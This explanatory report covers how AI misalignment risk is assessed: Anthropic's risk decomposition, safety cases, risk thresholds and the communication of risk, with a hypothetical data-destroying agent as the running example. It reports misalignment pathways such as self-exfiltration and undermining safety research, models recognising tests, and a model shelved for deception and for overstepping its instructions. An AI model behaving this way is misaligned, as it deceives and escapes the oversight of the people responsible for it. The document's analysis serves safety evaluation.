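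risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm unmitigated

The total is the sum over the three types. The main claims in Anthropic's argument supply words, not numbers, for the factors.

| Type | Probability and harm | Chance of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
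| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Three more claims support the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to reason, plan or act without leaving signs people could find. Claim 7 is that the assessment covers enough of the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. The assessment considers eight pathways, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment that somebody builds in deliberately is low.

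Anthropic lists ways this could be wrong. Covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, or their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Models may also have context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

### True by definition, and hard to measure

thezvi calls the decomposition an "accounting identity". Every misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent, so the parts must add up to the whole. The formula is correct, but nobody knows how to put values into it. The definition makes this harder, because a misaligned computation need not be observable, and the reasonable person who judges it may need tools that don't exist yet.

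The software company's estimate is also true by definition, because the number of destructive actions, times the share it can't recover from, times the cost of each loss, must equal the total loss. The estimate is still useful because the company can count the actions, practise restoring data and look up the costs. So the fair criticism of Anthropic's formula is that its factors are hard to measure, not that it is true by definition.

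Even without measurements, the decomposition has some value because assessors must address each type of misalignment, including types they have never seen. It also lets critics specify which claim they reject, instead of only disputing whether the overall risk is "low". For example, thezvi accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but rejects Claim 6, arguing that if nobody has noticed a fault, probably nobody has done much about it.

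The third factor in the formula has to be the share of *harm* that remains after safeguards, which can differ from the share of cases in which safeguards fail. Suppose a fault could take two equally likely forms, one causing 1 unit of harm and the other 99, and safeguards stop all of the smaller harm and none of the larger. The safeguards fail in half the cases, and multiplying the average harm of 50 by one-half gives 25. But the harm that gets through averages 49.5, so the correct factor is 99%. An assessor who thinks "our safeguards usually work" may have the share of cases in mind.

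According to thezvi, Anthropic's eight pathways are not a fair sample of what might go wrong, because the company had them in mind when it designed its defences. Success against expected threats is weak evidence about unexpected ones. The blogger also points out that in Claim 8 Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low, not very low. If that risk is part of the total, the total can't be very low, whatever the other claims establish. Anthropic could answer that its overall rating covers only misalignment that arises naturally, but readers would then need to know to add a separate low risk, which would have been obvious if the ratings were numbers.

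### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on the claims that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

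That example is an *inability* argument, since its claim is that the system could not do the harm. A *control* argument is that the system could do the harm but safeguards would stop it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system could do the harm but wouldn't.

According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report was the first safety case about misalignment from a leading AI developer. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. One lesson was that the traditional division into capability, alignment and control arguments was inadequate for today's models. The August argument mixes all three. Claim 1 is about inability, Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about trustworthiness, and Claims 5 and 6 are about control.

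The software company could build a much smaller case. Its top claim might be that the agent will cause no more than 50 permanent losses in an average year. It would follow from three others:

- The agent takes a destructive action on at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, or 1,000 times a year. The evidence is replayed customer requests and the experts' estimates.
- Staff recover the data after at least 95% of those actions. The evidence is practice restorations.
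- No single action destroys the records of more than one customer. The evidence is the agent's permission settings.

The company can be more confident in a weaker claim. If it treats the recovery rate as known, its earlier estimate gives a 95% chance that the average is at most 50 losses a year, but only a 50% chance that it is at most five. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and can be 95% confident because 19 out of 20 past forecasts of sun were right. A decision-maker needs to know both the claim and how far to trust it.

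### Assessing confidence in a safety case

Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, which works roughly like this:

1. Check the logic. If the lower claims were all true, would the claim above them have to be true?
2. Weigh the evidence for each claim at the bottom.
3. Search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads from it. People whose explicit job is to find flaws should do this, and some of them should come from outside the company.
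4. Resolve each doubt by changing the system or the argument, or record it as a risk that remains.
5. Give the claims at the bottom probabilities, and combine these into a probability for the top claim.

If a case needs all its claims to be true and the claims are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that they are all true. For eight claims that are each 95% likely to be true, this is 0.95⁸, or 66%. A case can therefore have strong support for each claim and still have about a one-in-three chance of containing a false one.

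An alternative is to add up the doubts. If there is a 5% doubt about each of eight claims, the total is 40%, so the chance that all eight are true is at least 60%. This bound is lower than the product of the eight probabilities, but it holds whether or not the claims are independent.

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about how people will use a system in future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

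If a claim is false, the argument fails to prove that the system is safe, but the system may still be safe. The 66% also applies only when the argument depends on every claim. If several different arguments each support the same conclusion, that conclusion can still be supported if one of them fails. Barrett and colleagues suggest using several arguments as a possible way to reach higher confidence.

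The probabilities are the weakest part. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them less subjective with a Delphi study in which language models play all the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, but that doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, though trying to produce them improved the argument.

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself when its safety case is good enough.

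### When claims share a premise

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the claims are not independent. Suppose the same eight claims all depend on one premise, which is 96% likely to be true. If the premise is true, each claim is 99% likely, independently of the others. If the premise is false, all eight claims are false. Each claim is still about 95% likely overall.

| | Independent claims | Shared premise |
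|---|---|---|
| Each claim is true | 95% | 95% |
| All eight are true | 66% | 89% |
| All eight are false | About 4 in 100 billion | 4% |

The shared premise makes the whole case more likely to be correct, because errors tend to occur together instead of being spread across the eight claims. It also makes total failure a real possibility. An assessor has to check whether each 95% already includes the doubt about the premise. If the assessor assumed the premise was true when estimating those figures, the chance that all eight claims are true is 0.96 × 0.95⁸, or only 64%.

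A shared premise is a bigger problem when several lines of evidence support one conclusion. Anthropic backs Claim 3 with four lines, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It rates the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Whether the stronger rating is justified depends on how independent the four lines are.

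Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model has a hidden fault, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the fault is absent as if it is present. One line of evidence reduces the probability of a fault from 50% to 25%. Four independent lines reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four repeat the same observation, for example that nobody has seen the model misbehave, the probability stays at 25%.

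Claim 1 in the August assessment is a premise of this kind. If models could hide their reasoning and actions well, the absence of visible misbehaviour would prove little, and thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, there is a 2% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and the safeguards stop half its harm. The remaining risk is 1% of the harm the misalignment could do. If Claim 1 is false, suppose the chance of misalignment is 20% and the safeguards stop nothing, so the remaining risk is 20%. With a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case in which Claim 1 is false, so further evidence about Claim 1 would probably be more useful than a stronger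 argument for any of the claims that depend on it.

The software company's case also has a shared premise, that the copy of its database resembles the live one. The replayed requests and the practice restorations both use this copy. If it contains a smaller share of messy records than the live database, the agent will look more careful and the backups more reliable than they are, and both errors will understate the risk. The company can check the premise by comparing the share of messy records in the two databases.

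## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The software company's directors must now decide whether the agent's likely losses are acceptable. Suppose they set a limit of $250,000 a year. The company's estimate, which it built from the agent's rate of destructive actions, has a median of $100,000, a mean of $266,000 and a 95th percentile of $1 million. The median is within the limit, but the mean and the 95th percentile are not.

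The directors therefore have to say which statistic the limit applies to. Otherwise, supporters of the release can accurately quote the median while opponents accurately quote the 95th percentile. The mean suits a company that runs many products and can absorb a bad year from one of them. The 95th percentile is a better choice if one bad year could bankrupt the company. The directors could also limit the chance, about 26% here, that the true average loss is above $250,000.

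### Four options

The company has options other than releasing the agent to every customer or abandoning it. It could start with a tenth of its customers, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It could also spend $60,000 a year on better backups, after which it would be unable to recover from 2% of destructive actions instead of 5%. Or it could test the agent on another 30,000 realistic tasks. If the experts' range is right, there is a 65% chance that the agent would take no destructive action in that test.

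The table gives the yearly loss for each option, assuming the agent's permission settings rule out the accident that wipes every customer's records.

| Option | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $100,000 | $266,000 | $1 million |
| Improve the backups, then release | $40,000 | $106,000 | $400,000 |
| Release to a tenth of customers | $10,000 | $27,000 | $100,000 |
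| Test longer and find no destructive actions | $60,000 | $100,000 | $330,000 |
| Test longer and find at least one | $300,000 | $580,000 | $1.9 million |

If the limit applies to the mean, the company can improve the backups, start with a small release, or release after a clean test, but only the small release qualifies if the limit applies to the 95th percentile. Testing gives the company evidence about the risk, but it makes the agent safer only if engineers fix the problems they find. If the agent takes even one destructive action during the test, all three statistics are above the limit.

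### Weighing expected costs and benefits

Suppose the agent's work is worth $600,000 a year more than it costs to run. To compare expected costs and benefits, the company subtracts each option's mean loss and the cost of any safeguard from the value of the work the agent would do under that option. It can expect to gain $334,000 a year by releasing now, $434,000 by releasing with better backups, and $33,000 by releasing to a tenth of customers. It should improve the backups and release the agent to everyone.

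By this rule, even a free test would be worth almost nothing. After a clean test, the better backups would save about as much as they cost. After a bad one, the company would still expect to gain $310,000 by releasing with better backups. The company would therefore have no reason to change its plan after either result, unless engineers could use a failure to improve the agent.

The rule counts benefits, which a limit on harm can ignore, and a company that applies it to many similar decisions should get the best total result. But it requires a probability for every important outcome and a value for each in a common unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators borrowed from aviation an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may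 not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances.

Adding up benefits and harms also hides who gains and who loses. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden that brings the country more economic benefit than harm to health. The neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive only a small share of the economic benefit, but the total would be the same if everyone shared both equally.

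### A fixed limit, and the aviation comparison

Koessler and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt *risk thresholds*, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. A company with a finished product has strong incentives to decide that the product's risk is acceptable, and setting the limits beforehand makes that harder to do.

However, the same incentives can then distort the estimate. If the software company's experts lowered their median rate by just 6%, the mean loss would fall to $250,000 and the agent would pass. No one could show that the lower figure was dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also think a threshold should inform a decision but not settle it while estimates remain this unreliable. For example, exceeding the limit could trigger more tests or send the decision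 to the board.

Someone also has to set the limit on acceptable risk. Many regulators have copied limits from other industries, but those limits differ. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

One of the best-known limits comes from US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. An airline that flies a million hours a year would take 1,000 years to reach a billion. The limit specifies the harm, the rate and the unit of exposure, so engineers who disagree about an aircraft are still estimating the same quantity.

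Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, and the software company would need 300 years to run that many tasks. Aircraft engineers can instead reason from parts whose failures they understand. AI developers know much less about why their systems fail, so a company that adopted the limit would have no way of knowing whether it complied. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges the difficulty of making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

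### Thresholds on capability

*Capability thresholds* avoid part of this problem. They specify which model capabilities would require a developer to add safeguards or stop. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they are the most common approach in companies' safety frameworks.

Testing a capability is easier than estimating a risk, but capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on attackers and defences. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, using a risk model to find the capabilities that would push risk above it, and then basing decisions mainly on those capability thresholds.

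The software company can similarly convert a yearly loss into a rate of destructive actions, which testers can measure. At its current recovery rate, a yearly loss of $250,000 corresponds to one destructive action in 40,000 tasks. With better backups, the same loss corresponds to one in 16,000. The company would therefore have to recalculate the limit on the agent's behaviour whenever its safeguards changed, even if the agent stayed the same.

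OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a capability threshold in use. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

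OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Meeting the threshold led to more safeguards rather than a ban, so OpenAI still had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not say what probability or amount of harm would be low enough.

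Anthropic combines the two kinds of threshold in its recommendations for the industry. One recommendation sets a capability threshold, which covers models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team, such as one with expert backing, to make weapons far deadlier than past disasters such as COVID-19. The developer of such a model should meet a standard for risk by making a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe. The standard does not define "significantly" with a number.

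The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues think a compute threshold like this is useful only as a first filter, because computing power is an even more indirect measure of risk than capability is. The EU Code of Practice asks companies to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. Two companies could therefore follow the Code in good faith and get estimates that are hard to compare.

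### As low as reasonably practicable

A limit gives a company no reason to reduce its risk further once it is below that limit. British safety law addresses this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Many industries combine this principle with two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and those below the lower limit need no further action. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

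The better backups clearly pass this test, since they prevent $160,000 of expected loss for $60,000. Suppose a second upgrade would cut the unrecovered share from 2% to 1% for another $100,000 a year. It would prevent only $53,000 of expected loss, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company might have to buy it anyway, because a cost about twice the benefit may not be *grossly* disproportionate.

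Critics often object to this vagueness, and also say that ALARP causes harmful caution and discourages innovation. But once the company has established that the risk is between the two limits, it only needs to know which safeguards are available, what they cost and how much each would help. It may know these things much better than it knows the total risk.

### Avoiding the worst case

Under the *maximin* rule, the company chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody has defensible estimates and the worst outcome is irreversible.

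The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing a society without knowing their place in it would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he relied heavily on the assumption that they would know nothing about their chances of ending up in any position. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would know those chances, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected utility. The case for maximin is therefore weaker for a company that knows something about the probabilities.

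The result also depends on which outcome the company treats as the worst case. If it uses the 95th percentile, releasing to everyone with better backups still gains $140,000 and is the best option. If it uses the 99th percentile, the same option loses about $500,000, and the company should not release the agent at all. A company can always imagine a worse case, so one that applied maximin strictly would hardly release anything.

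People often confuse this rule with the *precautionary principle*. In international treaties and EU law, that principle allows action against a danger that scientists reasonably suspect but have not proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was fine than to take off with a faulty one. An airline can accept this reasoning without always planning for the worst imaginable outcome.

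### Doing tolerably well under many assumptions

The company could also look for an option that gives tolerable results under many assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them. For example, it could test each option under six combinations of assumptions, pairing the low end, middle and high end of the experts' range for destructive actions with an unrecovered share of either 5% or 25%.

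Releasing now keeps the yearly loss within $250,000 in three of the six cases. Improving the backups does so in four, and releasing to a tenth of customers does so in five. Doing both keeps the loss within that limit in all six cases, with a yearly loss of $200,000 in the worst.

This approach suits a company that can describe several plausible situations but cannot say how likely each one is. The approach needs a list of assumptions, the result of each option under each assumption, and a definition of "tolerable". The list is the weak point, because adding more optimistic combinations would make an immediate release look better. Counting combinations also treats them as equally likely, a probability judgement that nobody has defended. Keeping the agent off the market is tolerable under all six combinations too, so the company also has to require some minimum benefit.

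### Treating real decisions like a casino

Few real decisions have known odds like those of roulette. Hansson warns that even when experts give an exact probability, the public still has to consider the possibility that the experts are wrong, which may account for most of the risk.

Most of the overall risk can come from the chance that the risk analysis is wrong. Suppose experts put the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis has a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possible mistake, so refining the one-in-a-million figure would barely change the total.

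Hansson accepts that people can't keep every doubt in mind and have to treat some uncertain things as settled. How much they can safely treat as settled depends on the stakes. Someone who has checked a revolver may say they know it is empty, but could still reasonably object if another person pointed it at their head and asked to pull the trigger.

The software company has likewise assumed that its permission settings prevent the agent from wiping every customer's records. That assumption is reasonable when planning for ordinary losses, but losing all the records would cost $100 million, so the company should check the settings again before relying on them.

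### Risks imposed on other people

The company's customers can read a contract and decide whether to accept the agent, but those customers' own customers, whose orders and invoices the agent may destroy, usually can't. Hansson argues that probabilities and values are not enough to judge a risk, because it also matters morally whether someone risks their own life or another person's to get rich.

Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would not work, because every driver slightly increases the danger to others, so any resident could stop anyone else from driving in their town. It would also be hard to defend a probability below which imposed risks don't count. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that, in theories based on rights, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it is unclear why imposing a small enough risk would not.

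According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson starts from the presumption that nobody may expose other people to risk. An exception is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each of them also benefits from being allowed to drive. People will disagree about what is fair, but the test is still useful because it requires the company to consider how risks and benefits are distributed, as well as the total loss.

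When a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant gets little or nothing in return for the risk. The software company could do better by compensating people for lost orders, as well as the businesses that pay for the agent. Releasing the agent to a tenth of customers puts fewer people at risk but doesn't reduce the risk to each of them, so the company should ask for volunteers instead of choosing the customers least likely to complain.

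Almost none of the people exposed to the largest AI risks have agreed to them. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That improvement would have made the model more useful, but it would also have made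 its tendency to overstep more dangerous.

The public explanation for stopping the model was its behaviour in alignment tests, not a dangerous new capability. The earlier Astra model had gone on sale even though it crossed OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. A company that looked only at capability thresholds could have missed the reasons for stopping the later model.

OpenAI disclosed the kinds of misbehaviour and said they were worse than in previous models. Its explanation left out what standard the model had to meet, how far short it fell, and what harm OpenAI expected from a release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company applied a fixed rule or made a judgement about this one model.

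Other evidence makes the bar harder to infer. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, while an older model tried in 56% of cases. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that the released Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did, although it often seemed aware it was in a simulation. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) cites that finding as a reminder that models already on the market carry risks too.

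Jasper Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right, but that no private company should make such decisions alone. The best model brings in money, and a competitor may take advantage of any delay. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same base model, and the public has to take its word that it will correct the faults. The argument about incentives is convincing, but a regulator would also depend on the company's account unless it had the test results and enough expertise to judge them.

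### Anthropic's cost-benefit judgement

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". On the cost side, it relied on its conclusion that each of the main risks it had assessed was low. The benefits it listed come mostly from its position as a leading AI company:

- It puts extra effort into especially beneficial uses, such as discounts for nonprofits and tools for scientists.
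- It develops safety practices that competitors can copy and governments can require.
- It publishes what it learns about AI and advises policymakers.

Anthropic counted only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole, which is stricter than claiming credit for everything AI does. It did not add up the benefits or compare a figure for them with the expected harm. It says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally.

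It also left a potentially large risk unresolved. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help or encourage less careful developers to build their own sooner. It said that faster progress could increase or reduce the overall danger, and called this a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". A large harmful effect could outweigh every benefit on the list, even if Anthropic's own models are perfectly safe.

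The report therefore gives Anthropic's reasons for thinking it should continue but doesn't show how the company weighed them, so a reader can't tell how much worse the risks would have to be before it stopped. Anthropic says the benefits will matter more to its argument if the risks rise, and a list of considerations without quantities would then be a much weaker justification.

### What the software company should do

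The expected-value calculation favours improving the backups and releasing the agent to everyone. But the calculation depends on a rate that the experts largely guessed, and many of the people who could lose data have no say in the decision. The company should improve the backups and then release the agent to a tenth of its customers, all volunteers, for three months. This would reduce the expected benefit by about $110,000 compared with a full release.

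The agent will do about 250,000 tasks in three months. The company should expect two or three destructive actions if the experts' median is right, and 25 if the rate is at the top of their range. If the company sees eight or fewer, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 16,000, which would keep the average yearly loss from a full release within $250,000. This assumes that staff notice every destructive action, that the backups work as well as promised, and that the volunteers' records are as messy as everyone else's.

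The directors should write down the limit, the statistic it applies to and the threshold of eight destructive actions before the trial begins. Otherwise, if the agent takes nine, someone is likely to argue that the threshold should have been ten.

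## Reporting risk to executives, boards and officials

The software company's directors will probably read only a page about the experts' estimates and the simulation. The wording of that page can change what they decide even if the estimate stays the same. Researchers have tested many of the choices a writer has to make, though mostly on students, paid volunteers and members of the public. Directors may read differently, but there is no obvious reason to think these choices don't affect them.

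### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" means less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability that the panel meant in each sentence. Some saw the sentences alone, some could also open the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

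A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% among people who saw no range in the sentence, and 17% among those who did. Printing the ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%, which is a useful improvement, but many people still misread a word with its definition next to it. Access to the table of definitions helped only slightly.

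Budescu and other researchers later ran a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, more than 11,000 people took part, and the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people interpreted the panel's words as intended, and 40% did when they also saw numbers.

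In both studies, people interpreted probability phrases as too close to 50%. A board may therefore think a "very unlikely" catastrophe is more probable than the writer does, and "very likely" small losses less probable.

### Vocabularies with fixed meanings

Other organisations also define their words for probability, but they define them differently. The table gives each organisation's most specific word for a given probability, using scales compared in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority.

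| Probability | EFSA | Climate panel | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Extremely likely | Very likely | Highly likely |
| 92% | Very likely | Very likely | Highly likely |
| 80% | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 63% | About as likely as not | About as likely as not | Likely |

An official comparing reports from several organisations has to know which scale each one uses. AI developers make this harder when they don't tie their ratings to numbers, as with Anthropic's "very low" and "low".

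These vocabularies also have the range compression that Cox found in risk matrices. The climate panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", applies to any event with a probability below 1%, including most of the catastrophes that AI risk assessors worry about.

### Whether words change decisions

Many organisations still prefer words to numbers for expressing probability. *Verbal probabilities* cites examples from intelligence agencies to doctors, and says that people often choose words to avoid false precision. A less respectable reason is that vague forecasters find it easier to stay credible after a mistake.

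In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested whether stating a probability in words or numbers affects what people do. They gave 200 people in the UK five lottery tickets each, with different chances of winning 200 pence. They stated each chance as a number for 51 people and as one of the climate panel's phrases for the other 149. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer then made a random offer, and participants sold the ticket at the offered price if it was higher than their own. Under that rule, people do best by naming what they think the ticket is worth.

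| Chance of winning | Phrase | Average payout | Mean price, number | Mean price, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | Unlikely | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | Likely | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | Virtually certain | 198p | 173p | 163p |

Some of the difference could have come from people misunderstanding the phrases, so Bodenberger and Thommes also compared the number group with people who had read each phrase roughly as intended, adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics. The phrase still lowered the price by about 14 pence at 50% and 23 pence at 75%. The effects at 1%, 25% and 99% were too small or uncertain to be clear. They attribute the lower prices to a dislike of ambiguity, since people who interpret "likely" correctly still don't know they have. They advise managers to use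 numbers.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only in part. At 50%, the phrase brought the average price closer to the ticket's average payout. At 1%, both groups wanted about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence, so stating the number did not help people value a rare event. The tickets also offered only gains. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that people may dislike ambiguity only when they stand to gain and the chances are moderate or high, so the result does not show how directors would react to a "likely" loss.

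Budescu and colleagues recommend expressing probabilities in both words and numbers. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers consistently criticise the use of probability words alone. A writer with room for only one should use the number.

### A single figure or a range

The company could report a median yearly loss of $100,000, or a 90% range from $10,000 to $1 million. The single figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, and the range doesn't show that the mean is $266,000. The directors need the range, the median and the mean.

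Analysts sometimes leave out the range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website that tested this. Stating uncertainty numerically had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing beliefs about subjects such as immigration affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

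Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Adding a range to a COVID-19 statistic may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. The company should accept a small loss of trust in its numbers, because an honest report should lead directors to trust a guessed error rate less than a measured one.

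People also notice how wide a range is. In the Illinois experiment, volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower interpretations. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest fitting each range to the evidence, so that one event might be described as "likely (66%–85%)" and a better-understood one as "likely (80%–90%)".

### Absolute and relative change

In the biosecurity survey described earlier, the median estimate of the annual risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had certain abilities. A report could call this a fivefold increase or an increase of 1.2 percentage points.

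An official needs both probabilities, 0.3% without AI and 1.5% with it, and can work out either comparison from them. "Fivefold" would also describe a rise from one in a billion to five in a billion, which would hardly be urgent. "1.2 percentage points" gives the size of the change but doesn't show that AI would account for four-fifths of the new total.

The same applies to safeguards. The company's better backups would cut the mean loss by 60%, saving $160,000 a year at a cost of $60,000. A second upgrade would then halve the remaining loss, saving $53,000 a year at a cost of $100,000. The percentages alone make the two upgrades sound about equally worthwhile.

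Some risk reports give no magnitude. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a carcinogen. The classification meant that processed meat can cause cancer, but many people took it as a statement about how much cancer it causes. A board told that a model has crossed a capability threshold could make the same mistake.

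### Frequencies and percentages

The experts' median rate is 1 destructive action in 100,000 tasks, or 0.001%. Neither figure means much to a director who doesn't know how many tasks the agent does. "About 100 destructive actions a year, of which about five cause a permanent loss" is easier to use, and it makes clear that the 5% recovery failure rate is a percentage of destructive actions.

Frequencies are easier to compare if they share a denominator. The company's limit of $250,000 allows one destructive action in 40,000 tasks with the present backups, or one in 16,000 with better ones. A hurried reader may think 40,000 is the looser limit, but the two are hard to confuse when written as 2.5 and 6.25 per 100,000 tasks.

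Comparing a rare event with a familiar one can help convey how likely it is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using familiar events such as coin tosses. A 25% chance is the same as that of getting two heads in two tosses. By the same method, the placeholder 0.1% chance that the agent wipes every record is about the chance of ten heads in a row.

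Frequencies can mislead when the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The company's 95th percentile is a loss of $1 million a year, which means there is a one-in-twenty chance that the agent's true error rate is high enough to cost $1 million or more in an *average* year. The losses would continue until somebody fixed the agent, and a company that could survive one such year might not survive five. The natural name for this, the "one-in-twenty case", could easily lead directors to expect one bad year in every twenty instead.

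### Stating the chance of harm or of safety

"There is a 10% chance of harm" and "there is a 90% chance of no harm" are the same estimate. Barrett and colleagues advise people who report on safety cases to state the chance of harm ("negative framing"), because the reassuring version may encourage risk-taking. They give the example of patients, who are more likely to accept a drug if they hear that 90% of people have no side effects.

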